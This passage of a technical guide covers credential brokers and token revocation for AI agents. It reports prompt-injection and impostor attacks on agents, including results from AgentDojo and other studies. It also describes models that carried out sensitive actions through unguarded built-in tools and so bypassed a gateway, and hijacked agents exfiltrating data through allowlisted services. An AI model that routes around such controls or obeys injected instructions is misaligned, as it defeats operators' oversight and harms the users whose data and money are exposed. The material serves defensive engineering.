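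An open network route is a risk even if the agent holds no keys, because a hijacked agent may find a credential in a document or receive one from the attacker, then call a service directly. Hartman draws on experience with cloud access security brokers, which companies use to control how staff use cloud services. These products work better when the network blocks direct access than when they depend on each user's software to cooperate, and a hijacked agent has no reason to cooperate.

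The operator can put the agent on an internal network whose only exit is the broker. Kodathala supplies a configuration that does this and also keeps the agent from reaching the host's files. OpenShell, NVIDIA's software for isolating agents, is less strict. It blocks outgoing traffic except to listed addresses and logs refused requests, so the operator can see which other addresses a legitimate task needs. NVIDIA warns that the agent can send data to any listed address. If a popular file-sharing service is listed, an attacker could receive stolen files through their own account there, even if the service itself is safe.

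To test the block, the operator should try to connect to each service directly from the agent's machine, by both name and numeric address. Every connection should fail. If a service responds with a login request, the test has failed, because the request reached the service and would have worked with a valid key. By this standard, the call to OpenAI in Kenney and colleagues' experiment shows that the vault did not release its key, but also that the agent's environment could reach a service unrelated to its task.

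Blocking is hard on a shared development machine, where other programs need the internet. Monitoring can partly make up for this. Each call in a service's own log should match an entry in the broker's log, and a call with no match suggests someone has used a credential outside the broker. This check detects a bypass only after it happens, and only at services that keep detailed logs.

### No overlapping built-in tools

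Many agent programs have built-in tools for running commands, changing files and fetching web pages, and adding a broker doesn't remove these tools. Kodathala connected a gateway to two such programs and left the built-in tools on. The models carried out the sensitive action through those tools without consulting the gateway. Kodathala doesn't report how many runs this involved, so the result shows only that a bypass can happen.

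Two tools could do the same job, and the models used the one without a guard, so they didn't need to break any protection. An instruction to prefer the broker would not be dependable, because a prompt injection could override it. The operator has to turn off the overlapping tools in the program's configuration.

Kodathala's software includes a checker that scans the configuration files of common agent programs and reports an error if the gateway and an overlapping tool are both active. The checker should run whenever the configuration changes, because an update or a new plug-in can bring a tool back. The operator can also test for this by setting the broker to deny a harmless action, such as writing to a marked test file, and then asking the agent to perform it. If the file changes, the agent can bypass the broker.

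Keeping all the downstream keys in the broker reduces this danger considerably, since a built-in web tool can't log in to a service without a key. But it doesn't protect anything that requires no key. For example, an agent with a built-in command tool can still delete files on its own machine after the operator revokes its token. To prevent that, the operator has to shut down or isolate the machine.

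### Testing brokers against attacks

Kodathala's study compared the protection provided by a gateway with that provided by the models themselves. It used eight attacks based on *Agents of Chaos*, a study in which 20 researchers spent two weeks interacting with live agents and recorded the agents' failures. In several attacks, someone other than the agent's owner asked the agent to do something only the owner could authorise. Kodathala ran each attack five times on each of 15 models, with different settings for randomness, and counted a model as refusing only if it never attempted the forbidden action.

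The 14 models tested on all eight attacks refused between 38% and 100% of them. Claude Fable 5 refused all eight, while DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each refused three. Claude Opus 4.8 refused half, although it was the most expensive model, at about 20 times the cheapest model's cost per case. A fifteenth model, Qwen3 Max, received four attacks before the provider limited access, and it refused one.

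With the gateway, attack success fell to 0% for all 15 models. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the caller was correctly identified as someone other than the owner, and the gateway's rules denied the dangerous tools to everyone but the owner. Kodathala accepts this and argues that the benefit is consistency, since the result was the same whether a model refused every attack or hardly any. This helps an operator who changes models often, but the 0% depends on identifying the caller correctly and writing the right rules.

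A separate comparison gives better evidence that identifying the caller helps. Kodathala tested two versions of a gateway on nine incidents from *Agents of Chaos* that a gateway could plausibly address. The full design blocked all nine, and a version that checked only the contents of each request blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner could legitimately request, so the contents alone gave no reason to refuse. Kodathala wrote both versions, so the comparison measures the value of one component and doesn't rank competing products.

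This check verifies who is giving instructions, while an agent token identifies the agent. If an attacker hides instructions in a document that the owner asks the agent to read, the token and the owner's identity are both genuine, and only limits on the request itself can help.

Kodathala tested that situation with the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. The gateway allowed payments only to known recipients. It blocked all seven calls that two models made on the attacker's behalf, including payments, changes to scheduled transfers and two attempts to change a password. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. On tasks without an attack, the completion rate fell from 100% to 80% for both models. If that one payment caused the whole drop, there were only five such tasks, too few to estimate how much the gateway would lower completion rates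 in practice.

The gateway did not reduce the number of successful attacks either, because neither model completed one without it. Under attack, Gemini 3 Flash finished 40% of its legitimate tasks with the gateway and 60% without it. Kodathala concedes that the gateway did more harm than good for a model that already resisted these attacks. An operator could lose fewer legitimate tasks by asking a person to approve payments to new recipients instead of refusing them.

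Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, start from a harsher assumption: the attacker controls everything the model produces. They wrote a broker in about 160 lines of code and compared it with a typical set-up in which agents pass one powerful token to one another. They tried four attacks:

- tricking an agent into misusing its legitimate access
- replaying a stolen token
- having an agent exceed the permissions for its task
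- taking over a sub-agent, meaning an agent that does part of another agent's work

All four attacks succeeded against the typical set-up, and the broker blocked them all. It also withstood 11 attacks on its own design, such as attempts to remove a token's limits or use a token whose parent the operator had revoked.

In 2,000 simulated cases, a hijacked sub-agent could perform an average of 1.5 actions with the broker and all 8,100 without it. The size of this gap depends on the simulation, where each task needed only one or two actions. If an agent's job required 500 actions, an attacker could perform all 500. More generally, the broker limits an attacker to the actions the task needs, and that number doesn't grow as the company adds services.

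The broker also rejected all 200,000 forged tokens that Dantuluri and Sundi generated, which is unsurprising because random changes have practically no chance of producing a valid cryptographic signature. The broker ties each token to the identity of the machine or process that received it, but in another test, a thief who could present both the token and that identity got in. An attacker who has taken over the agent's host may be able to present both, so this protection works mainly against thieves who copy a token and use it elsewhere.

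The evaluation has no live model and no real services. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the code. Their result shows that a small broker can enforce the limits it receives. It is a harder question whether an operator can write narrow limits that still allow real work. The only evidence from either study is the one legitimate payment in Kodathala's test.

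Operators will usually have to add such limits themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi examined three popular agent frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen) and found that none restricted the agent's authority by default. MCP's authorisation rules covered part of what they wanted, including short-lived tokens, but had no way to narrow permissions each time one agent passes work to another.

### Limiting misuse before revocation

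Even if the broker hides the keys from the agent, a hijacked agent can still use the broker to make calls for the attacker until someone revokes its token.

Kenney and colleagues' estimates support the objection. They scored eight threats by likelihood and severity, with a maximum of 25 points, before and after adding a vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a connection with excessive permissions fell only from 20 to 15. If a key permits deleting a database, an agent can still delete it through the broker. The scores are judgements rather than measurements, but the people who made them also make the product and had no commercial reason to understate its benefit.

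The broker can, however, restrict what the agent may ask for, starting with narrow permissions. The maintenance agent might need to read two tables in the database, mail reports to colleagues and propose changes to one code repository, but it doesn't need to delete tables or approve its own changes. Where the service allows it, the operator should also put these limits on the downstream key, so that a mistake in the broker's policy doesn't let the agent exceed them.

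An agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone unless the broker also checks the recipient. Kodathala's gateway can restrict file locations, web addresses, recipients and the amount of data written. In Kolhe's example, an agent forwards Salesforce data to an outside address. A list of permitted recipients would have blocked the message, even though the agent had legitimate access to both the data and the mail service.

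Anthropic argues against relying on narrow permissions alone, because limiting a token depends on an assumption about what a model can't do with it, and that assumption becomes less safe as models improve. The company used this argument to justify keeping tokens out of the agent's workspace, but it applies equally to a broker's rules, so an operator should review those rules when changing to a more capable model.

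Rate limits address the time before detection more directly, because they cap the damage an attacker can do each hour. Suppose the maintenance agent normally reads 20 customer records an hour and the broker allows 50. An attacker who goes unnoticed for two hours can read about 100 records, or up to 150 if the broker counts by clock hour, because a two-hour attack can span three clock hours. Without a limit, the attacker might copy the whole table in minutes, as happened with Cloudflare's support cases in 2025, and even a fast revocation would come too late.

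Kodathala's gateway limits the number of calls, but a single database call can return a million records, so the broker should also cap the size of each reply or the number of records in it. The gateway's limits apply to a whole workspace, so one hijacked agent could use up the allowance of every other agent there. Separate limits for each agent avoid this and make it easier to see which one is behaving unusually.

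For rare and harmful actions, a person can approve each request. Hartman's draft lets routine requests through automatically, sends moderately risky ones to a reviewer, and requires a reviewer with a physical security key or similar proof for destructive ones. The broker refuses a moderately risky request if the reviewer doesn't answer within five minutes. Reviewers who receive too many requests start approving them without reading them, so human approval works only if the first two kinds of limit have already removed most requests.

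Some misuse will pass every check on individual calls. Suppose the maintenance agent is allowed to read customer records and propose changes to a public code repository. If it copies a record into a proposed change, the broker permits both calls, and the customer's data becomes public. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, identifies how to limit the combined effect of many calls as one of the main unsolved problems. An operator can avoid the most dangerous combinations by giving the two jobs to separate agents that cannot pass data to each other.

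## Choosing a token that can be revoked quickly

The earlier estimates assumed that the broker refuses a revoked token within 5 seconds. Whether it does depends on the kind of token and on where the broker checks whether the token is still valid.

### Opaque and self-contained tokens

An opaque token is a random string that contains no information about the agent. When the broker issues one, it stores a record of the agent's name, its permissions, the expiry time and the token's status. The broker looks up this record each time the agent makes a call. To revoke the token, the operator changes its status, and the broker rejects the agent's next call. The broker should store a hash of the token instead of the token itself, because a thief who copies the database can't feasibly recover the token from its hash.

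A self-contained token, usually a JSON Web Token (JWT), contains its own record. The issuer, the component that creates tokens, writes the agent's name, permissions, expiry time and a token identifier into the JWT and signs it with a private key. Any enforcement point that has the matching public key can check the signature and expiry time without contacting the issuer. But revocation doesn't change the signature, so an enforcement point that checks nothing else will accept a revoked token until it expires. The documentation for Legant, a product that issues such tokens to agents, describes instant offline revocation as "physically impossible without a per-call round-trip".

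The broker normally issues the agent token and is the only place that accepts it, so it can look up the token in its own memory or database. A self-contained token would save very little time, since all of CapSeal's checks together took a fraction of a millisecond. An opaque token is therefore the better default. Self-contained tokens make sense if the enforcement points are too far apart to share one store, or if the broker issues tokens for services that accept only that format.

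The choice is harder when the agent presents its token directly to outside services, because each status check then needs a request over the network. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026) consider that case in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* and still judge the extra delay acceptable most of the time, but their paper is a design proposal and doesn't measure the delay.

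### Requesting a revocation through OAuth

If the agent token is an OAuth token, the operator can use a standard revocation request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) specifies how an application sends a token to the authorisation server along with its own credentials. The server checks that it issued the token to that application and then invalidates the token.

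Lodderstedt and colleagues designed the revocation request for users who log out or uninstall an application, and state that it isn't generally meant as a defence against token theft. It is awkward to use in an incident because the sender needs the token, which a responder may not have if the only copy was on a machine that the attacker now controls. The broker should therefore let administrators revoke tokens by agent name.

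The server returns the success code 200 both when it has revoked the token and when the token was already invalid, so a responder who mistypes the token gets the same reply as after a successful revocation. Code 503 means that the token probably still works and the sender should try again later. A revocation script that doesn't retry after a 503 may leave the attacker connected.

The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends that they support revoking access tokens. It also allows a revocation to reach some servers later than others. The delay depends on how each enforcement point checks tokens.

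### Four ways to check a token

The table compares four methods for an agent that makes 100 calls a second through one enforcement point. The cache time, polling interval and TTL are example values that an operator can change.

| Method | Longest delay after revocation | Requests to the issuer per minute | If the issuer is unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every call | None for new calls | 6,000 | The enforcement point refuses every call |
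| Look up and cache the answer for 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 12 | Calls succeed until the cached answer expires |
| Download a denylist every 10 seconds | About 15 seconds | 6 | The operator chooses between accepting and refusing calls |
| Rely on a 5-minute TTL | 5 minutes | 0.2 | Calls succeed until the token expires |

An enforcement point separate from the issuer can use introspection to ask the issuer whether a token is still valid. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015) defines a reply with one required field, "active", which is either true or false. The issuer has to check everything that could make the token invalid, including its expiry time, its signature and any revocation. A false reply should not include the reason, so the issuer needs its own record of why each token stopped working. Otherwise staff may mistake a revoked agent for one whose token has expired, and give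 it a new token.

Richer allows the enforcement point to cache replies, but not beyond the token's expiry time. Caching greatly reduces the load from busy agents, but not from an agent that calls once a minute, because a reply cached for five seconds expires before the next call. The enforcement point must also discard expired replies during an outage. Some caching software can keep serving them until the connection returns, which would let a revoked token work for as long as the outage lasts.

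A denylist contains the identifiers of unexpired tokens that the operator has revoked. Legant's issuer signs and publishes the list, and each enforcement point downloads it at regular intervals and keeps it in memory. In the documentation's example, the interval is 10 seconds and the server may supply a copy up to 5 seconds old, which gives the 15 seconds in the table. The number of downloads doesn't grow with the number of agents or calls. The list stays short because tokens drop off it when they expire. Each version has a higher number than the one before, so an attacker can't substitute an older list that lacks the latest revocation.

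If Legant's enforcement point can't download the list, by default it keeps accepting tokens until they expire, so an attacker who can block the download could keep using a revoked token until then. In an optional mode, the enforcement point refuses all tokens once its list is older than a set limit (30 seconds in the example). This is safer for agents that can do serious damage, but a fault in the feed then stops uncompromised agents too.

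*Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) describes a more compact kind of list. Each token has a position in a row of bits, and the issuer revokes the token by changing the bit at that position. At one bit per token, a million tokens need only 125 kilobytes before compression. The format can also mark a token as suspended, which lets an operator block an agent during an investigation and restore it afterwards. By November 2026 the draft had reached the editing stage before publication as an internet standard.

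Revocation through such a list can take longer than the list's update interval. Suppose the issuer publishes a new list every minute and each enforcement point keeps its copy for a minute after downloading it. If the operator revokes a token just after one list is published, the change appears in the next list, a minute later. An enforcement point that downloaded the old list just before then will use it for another minute, so the revocation can take nearly two minutes. Enforcement points can avoid the second minute by downloading each list as soon as it is due, but then they all send their requests at about the same time.

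The simplest method is to issue tokens with a short TTL and refuse to renew them after a revocation. Subramanian and Sengupta suggest 5 minutes. With 20 agents, that means only 240 renewals an hour. During an outage, every agent stops within 5 minutes because none can renew its token.

However, *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft discussed below, applies the term "short-lived" to any access token that lasts up to 60 minutes. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* page, tokens for its development service Azure DevOps generally last an hour, so without a faster signal, the service may take up to an hour to react when an administrator deletes a user's account.

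### Refresh tokens and the access tokens they leave behind

An operator can revoke a refresh token, the credential used to obtain new access tokens, and still leave the attacker with a working access token. The data-streaming company Redpanda offers a gateway for AI agents, with a command that revokes every refresh token the gateway has issued to one OAuth client (a registered application). According to Redpanda's *rpk ai oauth-client revoke-tokens*, access tokens already issued may continue to work until they expire, "typically minutes" later.

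Suppose access tokens last 10 minutes and an attacker has a stolen refresh token. At 10:00:00 the attacker exchanges it for a new access token. The operator revokes the refresh token five seconds later, and the gateway refuses the attacker's next renewal. But the access token still works until 10:10:00. If it gives access to 8 services, the remaining exposure is almost 80 service-minutes, more than the 72 service-minutes of exposure from disabling 8 separate keys by hand in the earlier example.

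Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that a server which can revoke access tokens should do so automatically when it revokes the refresh token behind them, but revoking an access token need not affect the refresh token. An operator who has to revoke them separately should revoke the refresh token first, because otherwise the attacker can use it to obtain another access token between the two revocations.

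Redpanda's command also forces every user who connected the named client to sign in again. If several agents share one client registration, revoking its tokens interrupts them all, so each agent needs its own registration as well as its own token.

The leftover access tokens matter less for downstream services behind a proxy, because the broker holds both kinds of token and the agent can't use either once the broker refuses its calls. The problem remains if the agent token is an OAuth access token that the broker checks only for its signature and expiry, or if the broker has issued access tokens to the agent.

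### Tying a token to a key

A sender-constrained token works only together with a private key, so a thief who copies the token alone can't use it. Two OAuth standards provide this protection:

- **DPoP**, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, has the agent's software sign a short message for every call. The message includes the type of request, the address, the time, a one-time identifier and a hash of the token. The token is linked to the fingerprint of a public key, which lets the broker check that the right key signed the message.
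- **Mutual TLS** uses the encrypted connection itself. The agent's software presents a certificate when it connects and proves that it has the matching private key. The token is linked to the certificate's fingerprint, so it works only over a connection opened with that certificate.

Mutual TLS needs no extra signature for each call, but it is harder to set up where another machine, such as a load balancer, decrypts traffic before it reaches the broker. That machine has to pass on the certificate details in a way an attacker can't forge. DPoP messages pass through such machines unchanged.

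Both methods can prevent harm before anyone detects the theft, which revocation can't do. In the earlier 20-agent example, the 16 service-hours before detection would fall to zero if the attacker had copied only a sender-constrained token. But that attacker copied all the agent's environment variables, so the protection would fail if the private key were among them. The key needs to be in hardware or a separate process that can sign without revealing it. Subramanian and Sengupta propose a separate module of this kind, so injected text can't make the model print the key.

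Companies already use the same idea for employees' devices. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) describes a setting in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, that requires tokens tied to a particular device. The setting is meant to stop an attacker from using a stolen refresh token to request access tokens from another device.

None of this prevents misuse by a hijacked agent. If an attacker injects instructions, the agent's software signs the harmful calls with the correct key, and the broker receives valid requests from the expected sender. An attacker who controls the host can also use a hardware module to sign calls without copying the key.

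With DPoP, an attacker who has even brief access to the signing process can have the agent sign messages with future timestamps, then use them from another computer along with the stolen token. The broker can prevent this by supplying a fresh random value that each signed message must include. When revoking the agent's token, the operator should also block the agent's key or certificate if the agent can use it to obtain a new token.

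### Sending revocations to other systems

The broker can enforce its own revocations, but other services accept some minted tokens and may not receive notice when the operator revokes the agent. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation announced final versions of standards for sending such notices.

The Shared Signals Framework lets a sender and a receiver agree on which events to exchange, whom the events concern and how to deliver them, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote the standards. The sender signs each event so that the receiver can confirm its origin. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (CAEP; Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines the events, including ones for a revoked session, a changed credential and a change in the information that a token carries. The events are meant for "human or robotic users", so an agent can be the subject of one.

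Suppose the broker has minted a token for the code host. To use CAEP, the code host first opens an event stream with the broker. When the operator revokes the agent, the broker signs a session-revoked event that identifies the agent and sends it over the stream. The code host checks the signature and ends the matching sessions. The event can include the time of the revocation, so the code host's staff can calculate how long the event took to arrive.

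The standard leaves several details for an operator to check. Its list of credential types includes passwords and certificates but not API keys, so the sender and receiver have to agree on their own label for those. The draft by Tulshibagwale and colleagues sets minimum requirements so that products from different companies can work together, but a product can meet them by supporting events for credential changes and not for revoked sessions. The sender can push events to the receiver, or the receiver can poll for new ones. Polling is the default if the receiver doesn't specify a method, and the polling interval adds to the delay.

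The draft also requires receivers to recognise a subject by email address or by an issuer's name combined with the subject's identifier, but it doesn't require them to recognise the identifier of a single token. An event may therefore apply to everything an identity is doing, including an employee's own work if the agent uses the employee's account. Giving each agent a separate identity avoids this.

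Microsoft built a version of this system before the standards were final. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the first public preview to October 2020 and the general release to January 2022. Entra and the services that accept its tokens notify each other of security changes, so a service can reject a token before it expires. Microsoft aims for services to respond almost immediately, but its general *Continuous access evaluation* guide warns that an event can take up to 15 minutes to reach them.

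The system also lets Microsoft issue tokens that last up to 28 hours, instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes, so users' applications keep working if Entra has an outage. But if an event gets lost, the token may remain usable for many hours longer than an ordinary one. An operator who adopts pushed revocation should be cautious about also lengthening the TTL, at least for agents, since the TTL is the fallback if the signal fails.

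Software accounts can also use the system, with restrictions. Collab365 Spaces' *Risky Entra apps can lose access tokens within minutes* (2026) reports that Microsoft can cut off a disabled, deleted or high-risk application's access to Microsoft Graph, Microsoft's interface to company data, within minutes. The application has to declare that it supports the feature when it requests a token. Operators should confirm that their agents do this, and a later test must check whether each service enforces the events it receives.

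A separate proposal, *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), would let a security tool order a revocation directly. The tool sends an authorisation server the identity of a user, and the server revokes all of that user's refresh tokens. Unlike the 2013 revocation request, this doesn't require the sender to have the tokens. The server should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but Parecki makes this optional because some servers can't do it.

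A successful reply, code 204, means only that the server has started the revocation. If both sides support Shared Signals, the server can send a session-revoked event when it finishes. The server must also require the user to log in again before it issues new tokens. This helps when the user is a person, but an agent may log in automatically with a stored secret. An attacker who has the secret could do the same, so the operator has to disable the secret too.

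The proposal also creates a new credential for sending these requests, and anyone who holds it can log out large numbers of users. Parecki recommends limiting each sender to the users it is responsible for. The IETF had not adopted the draft when it expired in August 2026, so an operator can't expect services to support it.

### How many calls get through after revocation

Measuring a revocation delay in seconds can obscure how much an automated attacker can do in that time. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, Okta, March 2026) instead counts the calls that succeed after a revocation. A 60-second delay allows 60 calls at one request a second, roughly the speed of a person, and 6,000 calls at 100 requests a second.

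Parakhin derives an upper limit for each of four strategies and tests them in a simulation that runs in steps called ticks. In the main case, one agent that synchronises sales data makes 100 calls per tick, and the operator revokes its credential at the start. The last column below applies the same formulas to 100 calls a second, with a network delay of 50 milliseconds, a check every 5 seconds, a TTL of 5 minutes and a budget of 50 calls.

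| Strategy | Limit on calls after revocation | Parakhin's case | At 100 calls a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notify immediately | Rate × network delay | 100 × 5 = 500 | 5 |
| Check periodically | Rate × (network delay + check interval) | 100 × (1 + 23) = 2,400 | 505 |
| Wait for expiry | Rate × TTL | 100 × 60 = 6,000 | 30,000 |
| Issue a fixed call budget | Budget | 50 | 50 |

The fourth strategy limits each credential to n calls, after which the agent has to ask the issuer for a new one. If the agent has made k calls with its current credential when the operator revokes its access, it can make only n − k more before the issuer refuses to renew. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but doesn't get any more calls.

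The simulation matched all four predictions exactly. This confirms that the program follows the formulas, but it is weak evidence about real systems, because the agent made the same number of calls in every tick and nothing varied between runs. The size of the budget's advantage depends on the chosen delays. In Parakhin's case, the network delay is one twelfth of the TTL. With the 50-millisecond delay in the last column, immediate notification allows fewer calls than the budget.

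The advantage also disappears for slower agents. In a banking case, ten agents each had a 50% chance of acting per tick. An average of 14.9 calls got through with immediate notification, 29.9 with a TTL and 32.3 with a budget of 60. The TTL did well partly because the credentials had only 20 ticks left when the operator revoked them. In a third case, the TTL allowed 184 times as many calls as the budget, but the credentials with a TTL never expired because it was set to 3,000 ticks and the simulation lasted only 300.

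Parakhin's simulation keeps the remaining budget in the agent and relies on it to request a renewal when the budget runs out. A compromised agent could reset or ignore the count, and a thief with a copied token wouldn't use the agent's counter, so the broker has to keep the count. If the broker has several enforcement points, they need a shared counter, because three separate counters with a limit of 50 each would allow 150 calls. Separate budgets for each service also add up, so 8 services with 50 calls each allow 400 calls in total.

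A smaller budget means more renewals. Reducing it from 50 calls to 10 increases renewals from 2 per 100 calls to 10. Parakhin also acknowledges that the budget limits the number of calls but not their effect, since an attacker can choose the most damaging ones. A budget of 50 does little to limit the damage if one call can delete the database.

A broker that has to count every call can usually check the token's current status at the same time, so a call budget is mainly useful where an enforcement point can't check a shared store on every call. If the broker checks status on every call, no new call succeeds after the revocation, and only the calls it has already admitted can finish. Their number is roughly the call rate multiplied by the average call length, so at 100 calls a second and 0.2 seconds per call, about 20 are in progress. The operator can reduce that number by limiting how many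 calls an agent may have open at once. The broker can also close the agent's open connections when it processes the revocation. This stops data from returning to the attacker, but the service may still complete a change it has begun.

### Matching the token to the agent's work

All these calculations should use the highest call rate the broker allows, not the agent's normal rate. An agent that waits for a model before each action may make less than one call a second, but a thief who uses the same token in a script doesn't have to wait. If there is no rate limit, the operator should assume the figures in the right-hand column below, even for a slow agent.

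An agent that does several kinds of work needs the level of protection that suits the most harmful call it is allowed to make. The call counts in the table are upper limits on calls after revocation, and the boundaries between rows are judgement calls.

| Harm one call can do | About 1 call a second | About 100 calls a second |
|---|---|---|
| Little, such as reading public data | Self-contained token with a 5-minute TTL (300 calls) | Opaque token with answers cached for 5 seconds (500 calls) |
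| Moderate, such as reading one customer's record | Opaque token looked up on every call (only calls in progress) | Opaque token looked up in memory on every call (about 20 calls in progress), or a shared budget of 50 calls if that is impossible |
| Severe, such as making a payment or deleting a database | Opaque token looked up on every call, with no caching, one call at a time and refusal if the lookup fails | The same, with a much lower rate limit for the harmful operation |

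## Deciding when to revoke and how widely

Once the broker checks tokens quickly, deciding whether and how widely to revoke is often the slowest step after detection. In the earlier example with 8 services, half an hour of discussion adds far more exposure than the time revocation takes. An operator can shorten the discussion by deciding in advance what evidence each response needs, who may order it and how to reverse it.

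### Six levels of response

The responses below run from the narrowest to the widest.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | What stops | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one permission | The agent misuses one kind of access because of a known fault | Tasks that need the permission | Restore the rule in the broker's policy |
| Suspend the agent | An alert that staff can't quickly rule out | All the agent's work | Lift the suspension, and the same token works again |
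| Revoke one token | Someone may have copied the token, but the agent and its host are sound | The session that uses the token | Issue a new token |
| Revoke all of one agent's tokens | An attacker controls the agent or its host | All the agent's work | Clean the agent and its host, then issue new tokens |
| Revoke a class of agents | Several agents share the cause, such as a malicious plug-in | Every agent in the class, including healthy ones | Check each agent, then issue its new token |
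| Close the broker | Agents with no known connection are misbehaving, or an attacker may have reached the broker | Every agent that uses the broker | Reopen it for one agent at a time |

Revoking a single token makes sense only if the agent holds several, such as one for each machine it runs on. When revoking all of them, the operator also has to stop the agent from requesting new ones.

Revoking too few permissions can leave an attacker in control of the agent. If the software-maintenance agent starts mailing customer records to an unknown address, removing its mail permission stops the mail, but an attacker who controls the agent could still post the records to the code host. Staff can safely remove a single permission only when they can already explain the behaviour as a fault.

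ServiceNow, which sells software for managing companies' AI agents, argues for matching the response to the risk. *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* (Anthony, 2026) reports an interview with Bhakti Pitre, who runs the company's AI security products. She would only pause and investigate an agent that had stopped producing results, but she would "pull the plug" on a sales agent if an injected prompt made it give 100% discounts when its limit was 10%. Pitre also wants responders to know which business processes depend on an agent before they stop it. ServiceNow has an interest in this argument because it sells a product that maps those processes. A short list of them, kept beside the broker's controls, would serve a small company just as well. In the discount example, a broker that refused discounts above 10% would have stopped the loss without a human decision.

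### Suspending first and revoking later

While a suspension lasts, it contains an agent as completely as revocation does, because the broker refuses every call in both cases. It is also much easier to reverse. The operator can therefore suspend the agent on modest evidence and decide whether to revoke its token once someone has read the log.

GitHub's guide to security incidents takes a similar approach. It advises responders to treat a threat as real if they can't quickly rule it out, and to scale back the response as evidence allows. It also warns against taking every available action in every incident, because some are far more disruptive than others. Adapted to a broker, the procedure might be:

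1. Suspend the agent unless someone can rule out the alert within five minutes.
2. Save the broker's log and a copy of the agent's disk before anyone restarts or cleans the machine.
3. Look in the log for calls from an unfamiliar machine, which suggest a copied token, and for unusual calls from the agent's own machine, which suggest a hijacked agent or host.
4. Revoke the one token if the evidence clearly limits the problem to it. Otherwise, revoke all of the agent's tokens and block new ones.
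5. Find out what else the same cause could have affected, such as other agents that read the same document, and suspend those agents too.
6. Test that access has really ended, and start looking for anything the attacker left behind.
7. Lift the suspension only if the alert was false. If an attacker may have copied the token, lifting it would let them back in.

How much evidence a suspension needs depends on what it costs to be wrong. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that acting now would prevent compared with waiting for a person, and C the cost of interrupting a healthy agent. Acting now is better on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means:

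p > C / (C + H)

If a suspension costs $200 in delayed work and waiting would allow $20,000 of harm, the operator should suspend the agent when the alert has more than about a 1% chance of being real. If closing the whole broker would cost $50,000 and prevent the same harm, the chance would have to exceed 71%. The dollar figures are invented, but most operators will find a similar gap between the two thresholds, so the same alert can justify suspending one agent but not stopping all of them.

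### What current products can switch off

Several companies now sell a "kill switch" for agents. The switches turn off different things, and some need several steps.

Okta's support page says an administrator has to operate its kill switch manually, by disabling the records for the agent, the application linked to it and the authorisation server that issues its tokens. After that, the agent can't get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire unless the administrator revokes them as well. If other agents use the same authorisation server, disabling it may stop them too. Elsewhere Okta has advertised a kill switch that can "instantly revoke all access tokens", so a customer should find out which description fits its set-up.

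When to revoke an agent's access, and how widely, depends partly on whether its calls pass through a broker. In July, Okta (2026) announced a broker called Agent Gateway, initially as a research release. Okta says an administrator can use it to cut off one agent without rotating credentials or interrupting the others. According to Okta's product documentation, deactivating an agent that uses the gateway also blocks calls made with unexpired tokens. If the administrator later reactivates the agent, it has to log in again for a new token.

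The same documentation lists separate controls for a single connection to a service, a key, an agent, an MCP server and the whole gateway, which cover most of the levels in the table. An administrator can't deactivate an agent's only key, so the responder has to deactivate the agent instead.

CrowdStrike released its AI Kill Switch on 3 November 2026. EconoTimes' *CrowdStrike Launches AI Kill Switch as Wider Agent Controls Remain in Development* (2026) reports that it uses a gateway to block an agent's access to its AI models. Without a model, the agent can't choose new actions, although the application around it may finish one the model has already requested. The switch has no effect on a copied token, so the token still has to be revoked.

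Reports differ on how much CrowdStrike's kill switch can do. Slashdot's *Can CrowdStrike's New 'AI Kill Switch' Shut Down Rogue AI Agents?* (2026) quotes the trade publication CSO Online as writing that security teams can terminate an agent, stop it from restarting and cut off its network access. EconoTimes lists termination on the agent's own machine among the features still to come. CrowdStrike's product page, *Falcon Guardian*, supports the narrower account, since it describes cutting off "designated AI models and providers" and lists blocking by type of agent as "coming soon". Until that feature arrives, blocking a model may also stop healthy agents that use it. Apeksha Kaushik, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told CSO Online that the switch is an emergency brake and "not a rewind button", because it can't recover data or reverse payments.

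GitHub and Microsoft have gone further and let administrators act on whole groups. In February 2026, GitHub let owners of enterprise accounts block single sign-on, the shared company login, for everyone but themselves while they investigate (GitHub, 2026). In June, it let users revoke all their own credentials in one action. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* announced a narrower option in August, which revokes one kind of credential, such as personal access tokens, for one user or a whole enterprise. If an attacker has stolen a personal access token, revoking only that type can leave the user's other kinds of credential working. But if a company's agents all use personal access tokens, revoking that type across the enterprise stops every agent.

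These actions are hard to reverse. GitHub's *Revoking your credentials* warns that users can't restore revoked credentials and have to create new ones, then update every program that used the old ones. For actions against all members of an enterprise, GitHub says that restoring the original state "could take months of work". Deletion also runs in batches, so a replacement credential created too early may be deleted along with the old ones. The bulk actions don't affect the tokens that GitHub issues to installed apps, so an agent connected as an app could keep working through the widest emergency action GitHub offers. An administrator would have to suspend the app separately.

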